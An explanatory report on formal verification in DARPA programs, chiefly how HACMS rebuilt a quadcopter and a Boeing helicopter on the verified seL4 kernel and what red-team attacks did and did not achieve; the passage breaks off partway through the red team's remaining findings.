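# What government-funded high-assurance software programs showed about verification against attackers

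## What formal verification promises and how governments test it

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or hardware design meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For decades the tools could handle only very small systems, according to *Formal Methods Examples*, a page by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the United States military. Since 2012 DARPA has funded attempts to verify systems of a useful size, in aircraft, processors and everyday software, and it has often paid professional hackers to attack the results. The attacks test how well the mathematical description used in a proof matches the real system, since the proof gives near-certainty only about the description.

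### From a coding error to a break-in

A program might keep a list of ten numbers in slots 0 to 9. When a message arrives over a network with a slot number and a value, the program puts the value in that slot. The slots are consecutive cells in memory, with the program's other data directly after them. The C language, still common in operating systems and vehicle software, does not check that a slot exists before writing to it. If the message contains slot number 10, the program writes the value to the first cell past the end of the list, overwriting whatever was there.

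Often the result is only a crash or a wrong number. It becomes a break-in when the sender of the message can choose the value and the cell holds something that affects security. The cell might record whether the user has administrator rights. It might also hold the address of the processor's next instruction, in which case the sender can decide what the computer does. Security researchers call the flaw a vulnerability, and they call an attack that uses it to gain unauthorized access an exploit.

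Real cases are not much more complicated. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a song file that played perfectly on a PC but let its makers run their own code on a car, because extra data in the file ran past the end of a list in the car's CD player. Reading past the end of a list can be as harmful as writing past it. Heartbleed, which two groups of researchers found in 2014, was a missing length check in a widely used cryptographic library that let attackers copy secret keys from a computer's memory without leaving a trace.

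A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Reading or writing past the end of a list breaks that rule, and so does using memory after handing it back to the system. Such defects are the largest class of exploited vulnerabilities in C and C++, at around 70%, according to *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). A memory-safe program can still accept the wrong password or let an unauthorized user write data. The attackers who planted a back door in the compression library liblzma, discovered in 2024, used the process for building and releasing the code and didn't need a memory error.

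### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Suppose the programmer sees the danger and adds a check that stores the value only if the slot number is 10 or less. The last slot is number 9, so the check wrongly allows 10. If the slot number is a 32-bit whole number, it can take 4,294,967,296 values, and only 10 does damage. A tester who tries 0, 5, 9, 11 and 5,000 sees correct behavior every time. A million random tries have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad value.

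A careful tester would try the numbers around the boundary and catch this flaw, but flaws that need several odd conditions at the same time are harder to guess. Automated random testing, known as fuzzing, is still very good at finding bugs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes leaving formal verification for fuzzing after twelve years because fuzzing worked immediately on systems with millions of lines of code. But fuzzing cannot show that no bugs are left, a point Donaldson takes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

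A proof handles the example differently. The requirement is that, for every slot number *n*, the program changes nothing outside the ten slots. There are two cases:

- If *n* > 10, the check rejects the message and the program writes nothing.
- If *n* ≤ 10, the program writes to slot *n*, so the proof must establish that *n* ≤ 9.

The second case fails because *n* = 10 passes the check but lies outside the list, so attempting the proof has revealed the bug. Once the programmer changes the check to *n* ≤ 9, both cases can be proved, and two steps of reasoning cover more than four billion inputs. The method is attractive because the same two steps would cover any number of inputs.

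### Code, specification and assumptions

The proof connects the code, the specification, and a set of assumptions about everything else. If any of these is wrong, the theorem remains true, but its guarantee no longer applies to the actual device.

The proof applies only to the exact code that was verified. If the manufacturer ships last month's version, with the old check, the proof does not cover the shipped program.

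The specification can be too weak. A program that throws every message away satisfies "changes nothing outside the ten slots", and so does a program that obeys anyone who sends a message. If the designers wanted only the owner to be able to change the list, they had to include that in the specification, because a proof shows only that the program meets the stated requirements.

The argument above also assumed that the list has ten slots, that no other program changes *n* between the check and the write, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Fisher and colleagues stress that results apply only where the assumptions hold, and mention bugs found in a verified compiler in the very parts that its proof had assumed were correct.

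A large recent result shows how the code, specification and assumptions fit together. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs were about the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. The specification was that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions, which were that inputs stay under 64 megabytes and that the processor and the Linux operating system behave like their mathematical models. Within those limits, the guarantee covers every input to 239 entry points, the places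 where a test program passes data to a library. The work also found hundreds of bugs, and *Pre-QED* (2026) notes that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. The proofs don't show that the libraries compute the right answers, because the specification didn't include that requirement.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold. For the ten-item list, a proof about the C source code leaves the compiler, the processor and the operating system in that set, along with the program that checks the proof. The security firm Trail of Bits described a flaw, since fixed, in the proof assistant Lean that allowed a "proof" of any statement, including false ones, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). Much verification work goes into shrinking the trusted computing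 base, because a flaw in any part of it can let an attacker violate the property despite the proof.

### Effort and strength

"Formal methods" is a loose term for a range of techniques, which Fisher and colleagues plot by the effort they take and the strength of the guarantee they give. The techniques that take more effort give stronger guarantees but cover less code.

Type systems, the rules a compiler enforces on every program in a language, are among the formal methods that take the least effort, and they work on programs of any size. A memory-safe language such as Rust combines these rules with checks while the program runs, so that an attempt to write past the end of an array stops the program instead of overwriting neighboring memory. The programmer doesn't have to write a proof, but these protections don't ensure that the program puts the right value in the right place.

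Static analyzers examine code without running it. A sound one misses no error of the kind it looks for, though it may raise false alarms. Facebook's analyzer Infer could process a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, fast enough to run before each change was merged. It looked only for uses of null references and failures to release resources.

Model checkers explore every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. With other tools, the programmer annotates the code with what should be true at each point, and the tool then searches for a proof automatically. Donaldson reports that these tools can be so fragile that renaming a variable makes a previously successful proof fail.

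At the expensive end are proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. A person writes out the argument and the software checks every step. This can establish full functional correctness, meaning that the code does everything its specification requires. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical ceiling at around 100,000 lines of code, with PhD-level experts doing the work. Their figures for finished projects give an idea of the price:

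| Verified software | Lines of code | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Routines for cryptographic fingerprints (SHA-256/HMAC) | 407 | 14,400 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 |
| seL4, the core of an operating system | 10,000 | 480,000 |

The proof is between 9 and 48 times as long as the code, and a small change in a program can require a large change in its proof. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise against verifying everything. They suggest verifying the parts that the safety of the rest depends on, such as compilers, cryptography and the software that isolates programs from each other.

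AI has made proofs considerably cheaper to write. Donaldson dates the change to the leading models of late 2025. The proofs for the 123 libraries run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and no team of people would have written that many. An unreliable author does no harm in the proofs, because the checker tests every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. Mistakes in the specification can still do harm. In the work on liblzma, people approved every change to the specification, while AI agents wrote and repaired the proofs. Most of DARPA's programs came before this change, so their costs are a poor guide to what the same proofs would cost now, but their experience with wrong or missing assumptions is still much more relevant.

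### What an attack tests

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can reach and can do. A security claim is hard to interpret without one, because a computer that is secure against one attacker may not be secure against another who has physical access and unlimited time. DARPA's first large verification program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), assumed an attacker who could not touch the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the design and all the source code. The program excluded physical attacks because a single remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

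The value of a test depends heavily on whether the attacker has the source code. An attacker who can read the code for the ten-item list sees "10 or less" and finds the flaw in a minute. One who cannot must send messages and watch for odd behavior, or take the compiled program apart instruction by instruction. That takes longer, and the attacker may run out of time. But the flaw is just as real, and secrecy is weak protection. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that adversaries are stealing the source code of American military systems. When a team with the full source fails to break in, its failure at least cannot be due to a lack of access to the code.

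A red team is a group of professional attackers whom an organization hires to test its own system. As with other forms of testing, finding a flaw proves that the system is vulnerable, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is secure, since attackers with more time or a different idea might succeed. Red teaming is still a natural companion to a proof, because a proof relies on assumptions that attackers can violate. They look for missing requirements and for weaknesses in trusted components.

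### How DARPA runs a program

The United States set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. By its own figures, the agency had a budget of $4.3 billion in fiscal year 2026. It has no laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) explains that it works through contracts, mostly with companies and universities, and that about 100 program managers decide much of what it funds. These managers serve for three to five years. They design a program, set its milestones in advance and can end a project that misses them. A project normally gets money for three to five years, just long enough to find out whether the idea works.

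A program usually opens with a public call for proposals and then proceeds in phases. HACMS had three phases of 18 months each. Several companies and universities worked together on each vehicle, and at the end of every phase they gave working vehicles to a red team, which tested whether the vehicles still did their job and how well they resisted attack. The red team was separate from the builders, but both worked for DARPA, and DARPA insiders wrote much of the published account. DARPA sometimes holds a contest instead, in which teams compete for prizes on a common set of problems.

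DARPA's *Structured for innovation* states that its awards for fundamental research carry no restrictions on publishing, while the agency may withhold the performance details of military systems. HACMS dealt with this by pairing an experimental quadcopter with a matching military helicopter. Anyone can download the quadcopter's code, but only researchers with ties to the manufacturer could work on the helicopter, so outsiders can check the quadcopter work far more closely.

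The main programs, with the year in which each was announced unless the entry gives other dates, are these:

- High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), 2012: verified software for aircraft and ground vehicles.
- Cyber Grand Challenge, final in 2016: a contest between programs that find, demonstrate and repair software flaws without human help.
- System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), 2017: processors that block common classes of software attack.
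- Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), 2017: tools for building resistance to attack into a system's design.
- Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software (V-SPELLS), 2020: tools for replacing parts of old software with verified ones.
- Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), 2023: proof tools for engineers who are not specialists.
- AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: a contest in finding and repairing flaws in open-source software with AI.
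- Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR), 2024: automatic translation of old C code into a memory-safe language.
- Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), 2025: AI that helps mathematicians find and prove results.

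## How the HACMS program rebuilt a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS began in August 2012 and ended with a final demonstration in April 2017. DARPA divided it between an Air Team and a Ground Team, each with an open research vehicle and a restricted one. The Air Team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed the seL4 microkernel. The group worked with the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, Boeing and the University of Minnesota. The Ground Team put seL4 on an Army robot called the GVR-Bot and on a self-driving Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large military truck. The main published papers are about the aircraft.

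### Two aircraft with the same layout

The Air Team's research vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, which it rebuilt as the SMACCMcopter. The team's military vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot in tests. The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft's movement. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs equipment such as a camera and passes commands to the flight computer. A quadcopter doesn't need two computers, but the team added a second one so that its results would carry over to the helicopter.

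Boeing's original software had 87,000 lines of C++ on the mission computer and 20,000 lines of C on the flight computer, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). The flight code grew to about 40,000 lines when Boeing moved it to VxWorks, a commercial operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. That was already about the most code that a full proof could practically cover at the time, and the mission software also ran on Linux, which has millions of lines. The team could not verify everything, so it needed a design in which most of the code could be wrong without endangering the flight.

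The new technology took over more of each aircraft from phase to phase:

| Phase | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New autopilot in a memory-safe language | seL4 underneath the existing Linux system |
| 2 | Second computer, with seL4 and a Linux partition for the camera | New mission software in part, with new checks on who may give commands |
| 3 | Complete formal model of the design; geofence | New code for part of the flight computer; geofence |

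A geofence is a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

The team also had to define "secure." Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized operator may order anything, including a crash, so the design offers no protection against someone who steals an operator's identity. They also assumed that attackers can always jam the radio, so commands may not arrive, but the aircraft can follow a fixed procedure when the link fails.

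Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, list four requirements for the quadcopter's mission computer:

- Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- Cryptographic keys do not leak.
- The flight computer receives no other messages.
- Untrusted software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the aircraft flies.

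All four concern which parts of the system can reach which others, and an operating system kernel can enforce such limits.

### The seL4 kernel and its proofs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a flaw in it can expose everything else on the computer. A microkernel, such as seL4, keeps this part as small as possible. seL4 does little more than run programs, divide up memory, pass messages and control access. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a record, stored by the kernel, that specifies the object and what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a channel can't send anything through that channel, whatever code an attacker runs inside the program.

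The central theorem about the seL4 kernel is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its abstract specification allows. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the kernel.

Klein and colleagues print a simplified excerpt from the specification for the scheduler, which decides what runs next. It amounts to picking any thread that is ready to run, or else idling, while the C version takes hundreds of lines. The theorem is valuable mainly because it lets the team prove security properties about the much simpler specification instead of the C code. If every behavior that the specification allows has some security property, then so does every behavior of the C code.

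The team proved three such properties, each relative to a policy, which is a list of the rights that each component has over the others:

- Authority confinement: no component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it.
- Integrity: no component can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another's data or activity without permission.

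Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved confidentiality for the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C. The proof excludes leaks through timing.

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, state integrity for a single call to the kernel. In simplified form, let *P* be the policy, *c* the component making the call, and *s*(*x*) and *s′*(*x*) the contents of an object *x* before and after the call. Then for every object *x*, at least one of the following is true:

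- *s′*(*x*) = *s*(*x*), so nothing has changed.
- *x* belongs to *c*.
- *P* gives *c* a right that permits this particular change, such as delivering a message to a program that is waiting for one.

The integrity theorem requires the rights that exist before a call, *R*(*s*), to lie within the policy *P*. Authority confinement guarantees that if *R*(*s*) ⊆ *P* before the call, then *R*(*s′*) ⊆ *P* after it. The theorem therefore applies to every later call as well.

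Suppose the policy gives the camera software only one right over anything outside itself, the right to send messages to the program that manages the mission. The cryptographic key does not belong to the camera software, and none of the software's rights cover it, so every call leaves the key unchanged, with *s′*(key) = *s*(key). One can conclude this without reading the camera's code or the Linux system underneath it.

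The theorem does not cover policies that would make separating components pointless, such as one that gives the camera software full control over the mission manager. Sewell and colleagues treat the right to hand capabilities to another component as equivalent to full control. Some systems need a component with such powers, for example to shut down and restart others, and its code then needs its own proof.

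Once functional correctness had been proved, these further proofs took comparatively little effort. Integrity and authority confinement together required 10,500 lines of proof and about ten person-months. The work revealed no violations in the kernel, although an earlier proof had revealed a few in the specification, which the team removed.

Proving functional correctness took much more work. Fisher and colleagues count two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for the 480,000-line proof, and another nine for general proof tools. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years in all. They suggest two reasons for the gap. Correct behavior is very hard to state for a kernel but easy to state for a compiler, since the compiled program must do what the source program specifies. A compiler also works in separate stages that can have separate proofs, while the parts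 of a microkernel depend on each other.

Klein and colleagues count 18 person-years for all the proofs specific to seL4 and two for design and coding, for a total of 20. A comparable unverified microkernel took six person-years, so they estimate that verification multiplied the effort by 3.3. That comparison seems to leave out the work on general tools. But a kernel's proofs can serve many systems, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system suited to the method would need only person-weeks of additional proof work. The seL4 kernel is slightly slower at passing messages than an unverified kernel that Fisher and colleagues use for comparison, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206.

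### From the kernel to a whole aircraft

A verified kernel enforces whatever policy it is configured with, even a flawed one. The Air Team therefore needed evidence that the design was right, that the components worked correctly, and that the finished software matched the design.

Engineers described the design in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL). An AADL model lists the computers, programs and connections in a system, but not each program's code. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built two tools to analyze these models.

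In AGREE, each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. AGREE tries to prove that the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole, and if it cannot, it produces a scenario in which the whole violates its contract. The team used it on the protocol that lets several ground stations share control of the helicopter. One station may be allowed to steer the camera but not to change the route, and the aircraft must not act on a command that the sending station lacks the authority to give. AGREE assumes that the smallest components meet their contracts, so engineers have to check this some other way, for example by testing.

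Resolute builds an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a requirement. Cofer and colleagues give the example of a claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This claim depends on the encryption being sound and on every command being decrypted before anything acts on it. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing connections through the system model, so the argument fails if an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses decryption. The soundness of the encryption needs separate evidence.

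To write the components, Galois created Ivory, a programming language that produces C code. Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause most memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers cannot be null, and programs cannot do pointer arithmetic or request new memory while running. *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* (Hickey, Pike and colleagues, 2014) reports that Galois wrote a full autopilot with Ivory in under two engineer-years. About 10,000 lines of source generated 50,000 lines of C. According to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in all. Like other memory-safe languages, Ivory does not ensure that the code is correct.

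A tool called Trusted Build then generated the final software from the AADL model, including task priorities, operating system settings and the code that carries messages between components. Automation matters because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could open a path that the design forbids. Most of Trusted Build was unverified, but on seL4 a component platform called CAmkES also generated proofs that the access rights matched the component diagram.

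The evidence for different parts of the aircraft varied widely:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proofs of functional correctness and security |
| Access rights between components | Automatic proof that they match the component diagram |
| Startup program that sets those rights | Proof about a precise model of the program, not its code |
| Geofence | Proof of functional correctness |
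| Communication, cryptography and mission management | Memory-safe language, without a full correctness proof |
| Network component on the helicopter | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Flight computer's operating system | Verified on the quadcopter (eChronos); unverified on the helicopter (VxWorks) |
| Trusted Build | Mostly unverified |
| Linux and the camera software | None; the team expected it to have flaws |

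The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks because of its particular hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer communicates with the outside world only through the mission computer. If an attacker got a harmful message past the mission computer, it would reach a flight computer running an unverified operating system.

### The retrofit in four steps

Klein and colleagues compare the work on the helicopter to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and they describe a simplified version of that work for the mission computer. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, using tools and components from the research teams.

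1. The engineers moved the entire existing system, Linux included, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer in which an operating system can run as though it had the hardware to itself. This step adds no security, since an attacker who breaks in still finds everything in one place, but it makes the next step possible.
2. They split the system into several partitions. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground station, another handled navigation by camera, and a small separate component gave both access to the network. The channels between them had to be as narrow as possible. Finer divisions isolate the parts better, but they also mean more redesign and more time spent passing messages.
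3. They replaced the virtual machine for ground communication with native components, which run directly on seL4 without Linux. The new communication, cryptography and mission management code was in Ivory. The camera and WiFi stayed in a Linux virtual machine, because the engineers judged that rewriting them was not worth the effort.
4. The team assessed the security of the whole by asking what an attacker could do after taking over each component. An attacker in the network component could insert or alter packets, but without the key could not turn them into valid commands. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager.

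The retrofit isolates or replaces Boeing's old code rather than verifying it. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing software because the verifiers first have to work out from the code and documents what it was supposed to do.

### One forged command and one compromised camera

Suppose an attacker who doesn't have the key sends the finished quadcopter a correctly formatted command to fly somewhere else. The radio component receives the command and passes it to the cryptography component, which drops it because authentication fails, so the command never reaches the flight computer.

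A more capable attacker might find a flaw in the radio component and take it over. That still doesn't give access to the flight computer, because only the cryptography component has a channel to the driver for the link between the two computers. The radio component can't read the key either. The attacker would have to break the cryptography component itself or steal the key from somewhere else, such as the ground station. An attacker with a stolen key counts as an authorized operator and can command the aircraft.

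Suppose the helicopter's camera arrives from the supplier with malicious software, and the attacker gains full administrator rights in the Linux virtual machine. The attacker can ruin the camera's pictures, but the integrity property prevents them from overwriting the mission manager's memory, and the confidentiality property prevents them from reading the keys. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, but designers can block this with a hardware unit that limits which addresses a device can reach. DARPA's red team later received this kind of access to the virtual machine and did not break out.

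The attacker can still send false data through the camera's legitimate channel to the mission manager, and the kernel will deliver it as reliably as true data. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the mission manager validates what it receives from the camera, but the kernel's theorems don't cover that check. If a false reading passed that check, the geofence would still limit where the helicopter could go.

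### Where the proofs stopped

Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved about the quadcopter as a whole in Phase 1:

- The software is memory-safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- Every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually leads to action by the motor controller.

The last of these is important because a quadcopter that ignored everyone would satisfy the other two.

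For the final design, Klein and colleagues had theorems about the kernel, its configuration and one type of communication between components, the remote procedure call. They still relied on an informal argument to get from those theorems to the security of the whole system, and that argument assumed that the cryptography was strong and correctly implemented. They thought a machine-checked theorem for the whole system was feasible but needed more work.

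The kernel's own proofs also had a gap. In 2018 the full set, down to the compiled machine code, was current for the ARMv7 processor design. Klein and colleagues report only functional correctness for the version with hardware support for virtual machines. Both aircraft used virtual machines to contain Linux, so the strongest published theorems did not automatically apply to the configuration either aircraft flew.

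Klein and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the method can establish only properties that the separation of components enforces. It can show that the camera cannot send commands to the flight computer, but it cannot show that the helicopter chooses a safe route, because that depends on what the navigation code computes, and isolating the code does not make its answers right. The benefits also shrink if connections between components change while the system runs, or if security depends on many or very large trusted components. To extend the method, Klein and colleagues proposed a library of verified parts, such as file systems, drivers and filters for incoming data. Engineers would then have to show that the parts remain secure in combination, which raises difficult problems about programs running at the same time and about information passing through trusted components.

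## What attackers could and could not do to the HACMS vehicles

The HACMS proofs covered only parts of each vehicle, and an informal argument connected those parts. DARPA hired a red team, led by the nonprofit engineering company Draper Laboratory, to look for gaps. Draper's subcontractor Assured Information Security made most of the break-in attempts, while Draper and Oxford University built tools to analyze the builders' code. The team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved than most of what DARPA and the builders have published about the tests.

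### The rules

HACMS assumed a remote attacker with full knowledge of the vehicle, so the red team received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. Its members also took part in design meetings, according to *DARPA's HACMS Program*, a short summary by Fisher, the computer scientist who started the program. Cofer and colleagues call the red team "friendly adversaries" because the builders used its findings to improve the next version.

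Hardware flaws, radio jamming and harmful commands from an authorized operator did not count as attacks. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what an authorized operator may do with a military drone.

The attackers' starting position improved as the program went on:

| Test | Where the attackers started |
|---|---|
| Baseline, early 2013 | Free to study the original vehicles for six weeks |
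| After Phase 1 | Outside the rebuilt quadcopter, with only a wireless link |
| After Phase 2 | Outside the vehicle, and then inside its Linux partition with administrator rights |
| Phase 3 flights, 2017 | On an infected USB device, and inside the camera software |

The 2017 flights relaxed the rule against physical access, because somebody has to carry a USB device to the aircraft and plug it in.

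After each phase, the testers ran an open-ended assessment in which they chose their own attacks, so they could find flaws that nobody had thought of. They began by reading the manuals and watching the system do its normal work. Then they sketched how they would have built it under the same deadlines, to guess where the builders had taken shortcuts. After that they took the hardware and software apart, probed the components one at a time, and wrote a test for each suspected weakness. They used what they learned in each round to choose targets for the next.

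### The open-ended assessments

By February 2013, the red team had taken control of all the research platforms in the baseline assessment, Trustworthy Systems reports. The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight and told it to ignore its operator. They crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably cared more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

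Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack, according to DARPA's case study. The red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. The attackers then got into the flight computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. The builders used the list of flaws to decide what to verify, but set some aside as outside the program's goals. When a new vehicle joined at the start of Phase 3, the red team gave it the same initial assessment and again found substantial vulnerabilities.

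The builders delivered the new quadcopter software 16 months into the program. The red team had six weeks and the full source code but failed to disrupt the quadcopter's flight by wireless attack. A penetration tester at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet."

At that stage the quadcopter had one computer, no seL4, and no Linux partition with a camera. The test therefore covered the memory-safe code and the checks that reject bad messages, but could not show whether the design would contain an attacker who had already got in. The quadcopter also had a small attack surface. Without credentials, an attacker could not make it act on any message, and even with them could send only the few kinds of message it expected. The quadcopter did slightly less than the original, with about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route of GPS points.

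Phase 2 tested whether seL4 could contain an attacker within a separate partition that now held Linux and the camera software. The red team again spent six weeks trying to break in remotely, this time to the helicopter as well, and again failed. The testers also received administrator rights in the Linux partition, which communicated with several hardware devices, so they could install and run any program there.

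The attackers could not get out of the Linux partition or disrupt the vehicle from inside it. In one test, they attacked from that partition while the quadcopter was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight.

This is the strongest result in the program, because it didn't depend on whether the red team could find a first way in. A system with millions of lines of unverified code will have flaws, so the test let the attackers start as if they had already exploited one. DARPA's case study attributes the result to a mathematical guarantee that the hackers would stay in their partition. That slightly overstates what was proved, because the most complete seL4 theorems did not cover the kernel version with hardware support for virtual machines. For the systems that flew, the six weeks of failed attempts therefore add evidence beyond the theorems.

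According to Fisher's summary, the red team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the baseline. But Draper Laboratory reports that the assessments after each phase, together with regular contact between the teams, exposed many additional vulnerabilities, which the builders then removed. Both accounts can be true if none of them let the testers disrupt a re-engineered vehicle, or if the vulnerabilities were in parts that the builders had not yet replaced.

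In its work on the builders' Ivory code, Draper Laboratory also reports a replay attack that testers had found by hand. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The message can pass authentication because an authorized operator created it. A proof that a drone drops every unauthenticated message rules out replay attacks only if the specification also requires the drone to accept each message no more than once.

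Draper and Oxford tried out their tools on the replay attack. One tool translated the C code into a model whose behaviors are sequences of events, such as writing to memory. A model checker called FDR then compared these sequences with those a specification allows and found the attack. The same approach gave a full proof for a much smaller program, which blinks two lights. Formal methods were useful to the attackers too, at least on code small enough for the model checker.

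### Staged attacks in flight

In the program's best-known test flights, a team launched an attack it had prepared in advance. Cofer and colleagues describe pairs of quadcopter flights under the same attack, one with ordinary software and one with the verified design. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) explains what happened in each.

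On the ordinary quadcopter, the attackers got in over an unprotected WiFi link and used a memory flaw in the commercial camera software to reach the encryption keys. They replaced the keys with their own, which shut out the real ground station and gave them control of the aircraft. On the verified quadcopter, they could still interrupt the camera, but the camera's partition had no access to the keys or to the interface with the flight computer.

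In the first of two attacks on the helicopter, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the USB port for storing flight data infected the data-logging software. On the original helicopter, the malware then spread to the camera's control software and stowed the camera. The helicopter can use its camera for guidance, for example to circle a point on the ground, so the crew had to abandon the mission. On the re-engineered helicopter, the data logger and the camera software each had their own partition and their own copy of Linux. The malware took over the data logger but did not spread beyond it.

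The second attack simulated a supplier who had planted malicious code in the camera software. The code tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The new design stopped this as well.

These flights show clearly what isolation achieves, because the attack was the same and only the software differed. They are weaker evidence about attacks nobody had planned, since the builders knew which routes the attackers would take and had designed the partitions to block them.

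DARPA's case study describes the six-week assessment, the partition test, the flights and a later hacking event as an unbroken series of failed attacks. It also differs from other accounts on who was aboard the helicopter. According to DARPA, two test pilots were at the controls while the red team attacked, and the agency was willing to risk their lives. DARPA (2025) repeats this in a document on its military systems work. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with one safety pilot who did not touch the controls.

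The accounts may describe different flights. DARPA adds that the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew, while Fisher and colleagues attribute the same remark to a single safety pilot at the end of Phase 2, about a year and a half earlier. The helicopter can carry up to two people, so either number is possible. Cofer and colleagues explain that the safety pilot can disable and override the autonomous system, which qualifies the claim about risking lives. Putting anyone on board still showed confidence, given what the red team had done to the same type of helicopter in 2013.

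### The open challenge in 2021

On August 6, 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to try to break in. Nobody succeeded, according to Ray Richards, a DARPA program manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The quadcopter could not fly during the challenge, partly because of flight safety rules.

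Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, also gave a presentation at the event. The Aerospace Village, the convention's section on aircraft and spacecraft, listed it as "Steal This Drone". Cofer showed a video of a red team stealing a quadcopter through its camera and flying it back to the team's base. The quadcopter was running the ordinary version of the software. Cofer explained that on the verified version, an attacker could crash the camera's whole virtual machine, but the legitimate operator could restart it from the ground.

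Gernot Heiser (2021), in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, told the kernel's users that seL4 had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". Neither this announcement nor Air Force Magazine reported how many people tried, how long they spent or what access they had. The quadcopter's code had been public for years, so a determined visitor could have prepared. But without those details, the challenge adds little to the evidence from the earlier assessments, in which professionals had the source code, six weeks and administrator rights on board.

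### What the red team still found

DARPA's case study says the helicopter's system "has yet to be successfully hacked." McKenna quotes Cofer, one of the builders, as saying in 2017 that the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

Draper Laboratory's report, which covers both the ground vehicles and the aircraft, appeared a few weeks later. Draper credited the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but wrote that vulnerabilities remained in the final systems. It sorted the remaining problems into three categories.

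The first is weak specifications, where the formal requirement did not match what people wanted. The red team found a way for one of the air vehicles to violate its geofence. The helicopter's geofence software had a proof of functional correctness, but such a proof does not help if the specification is wrong. A specification might require the software to order a turn as soon as the aircraft reaches the boundary. The software could meet that requirement and the aircraft would still cross the boundary, because it needs room to turn.

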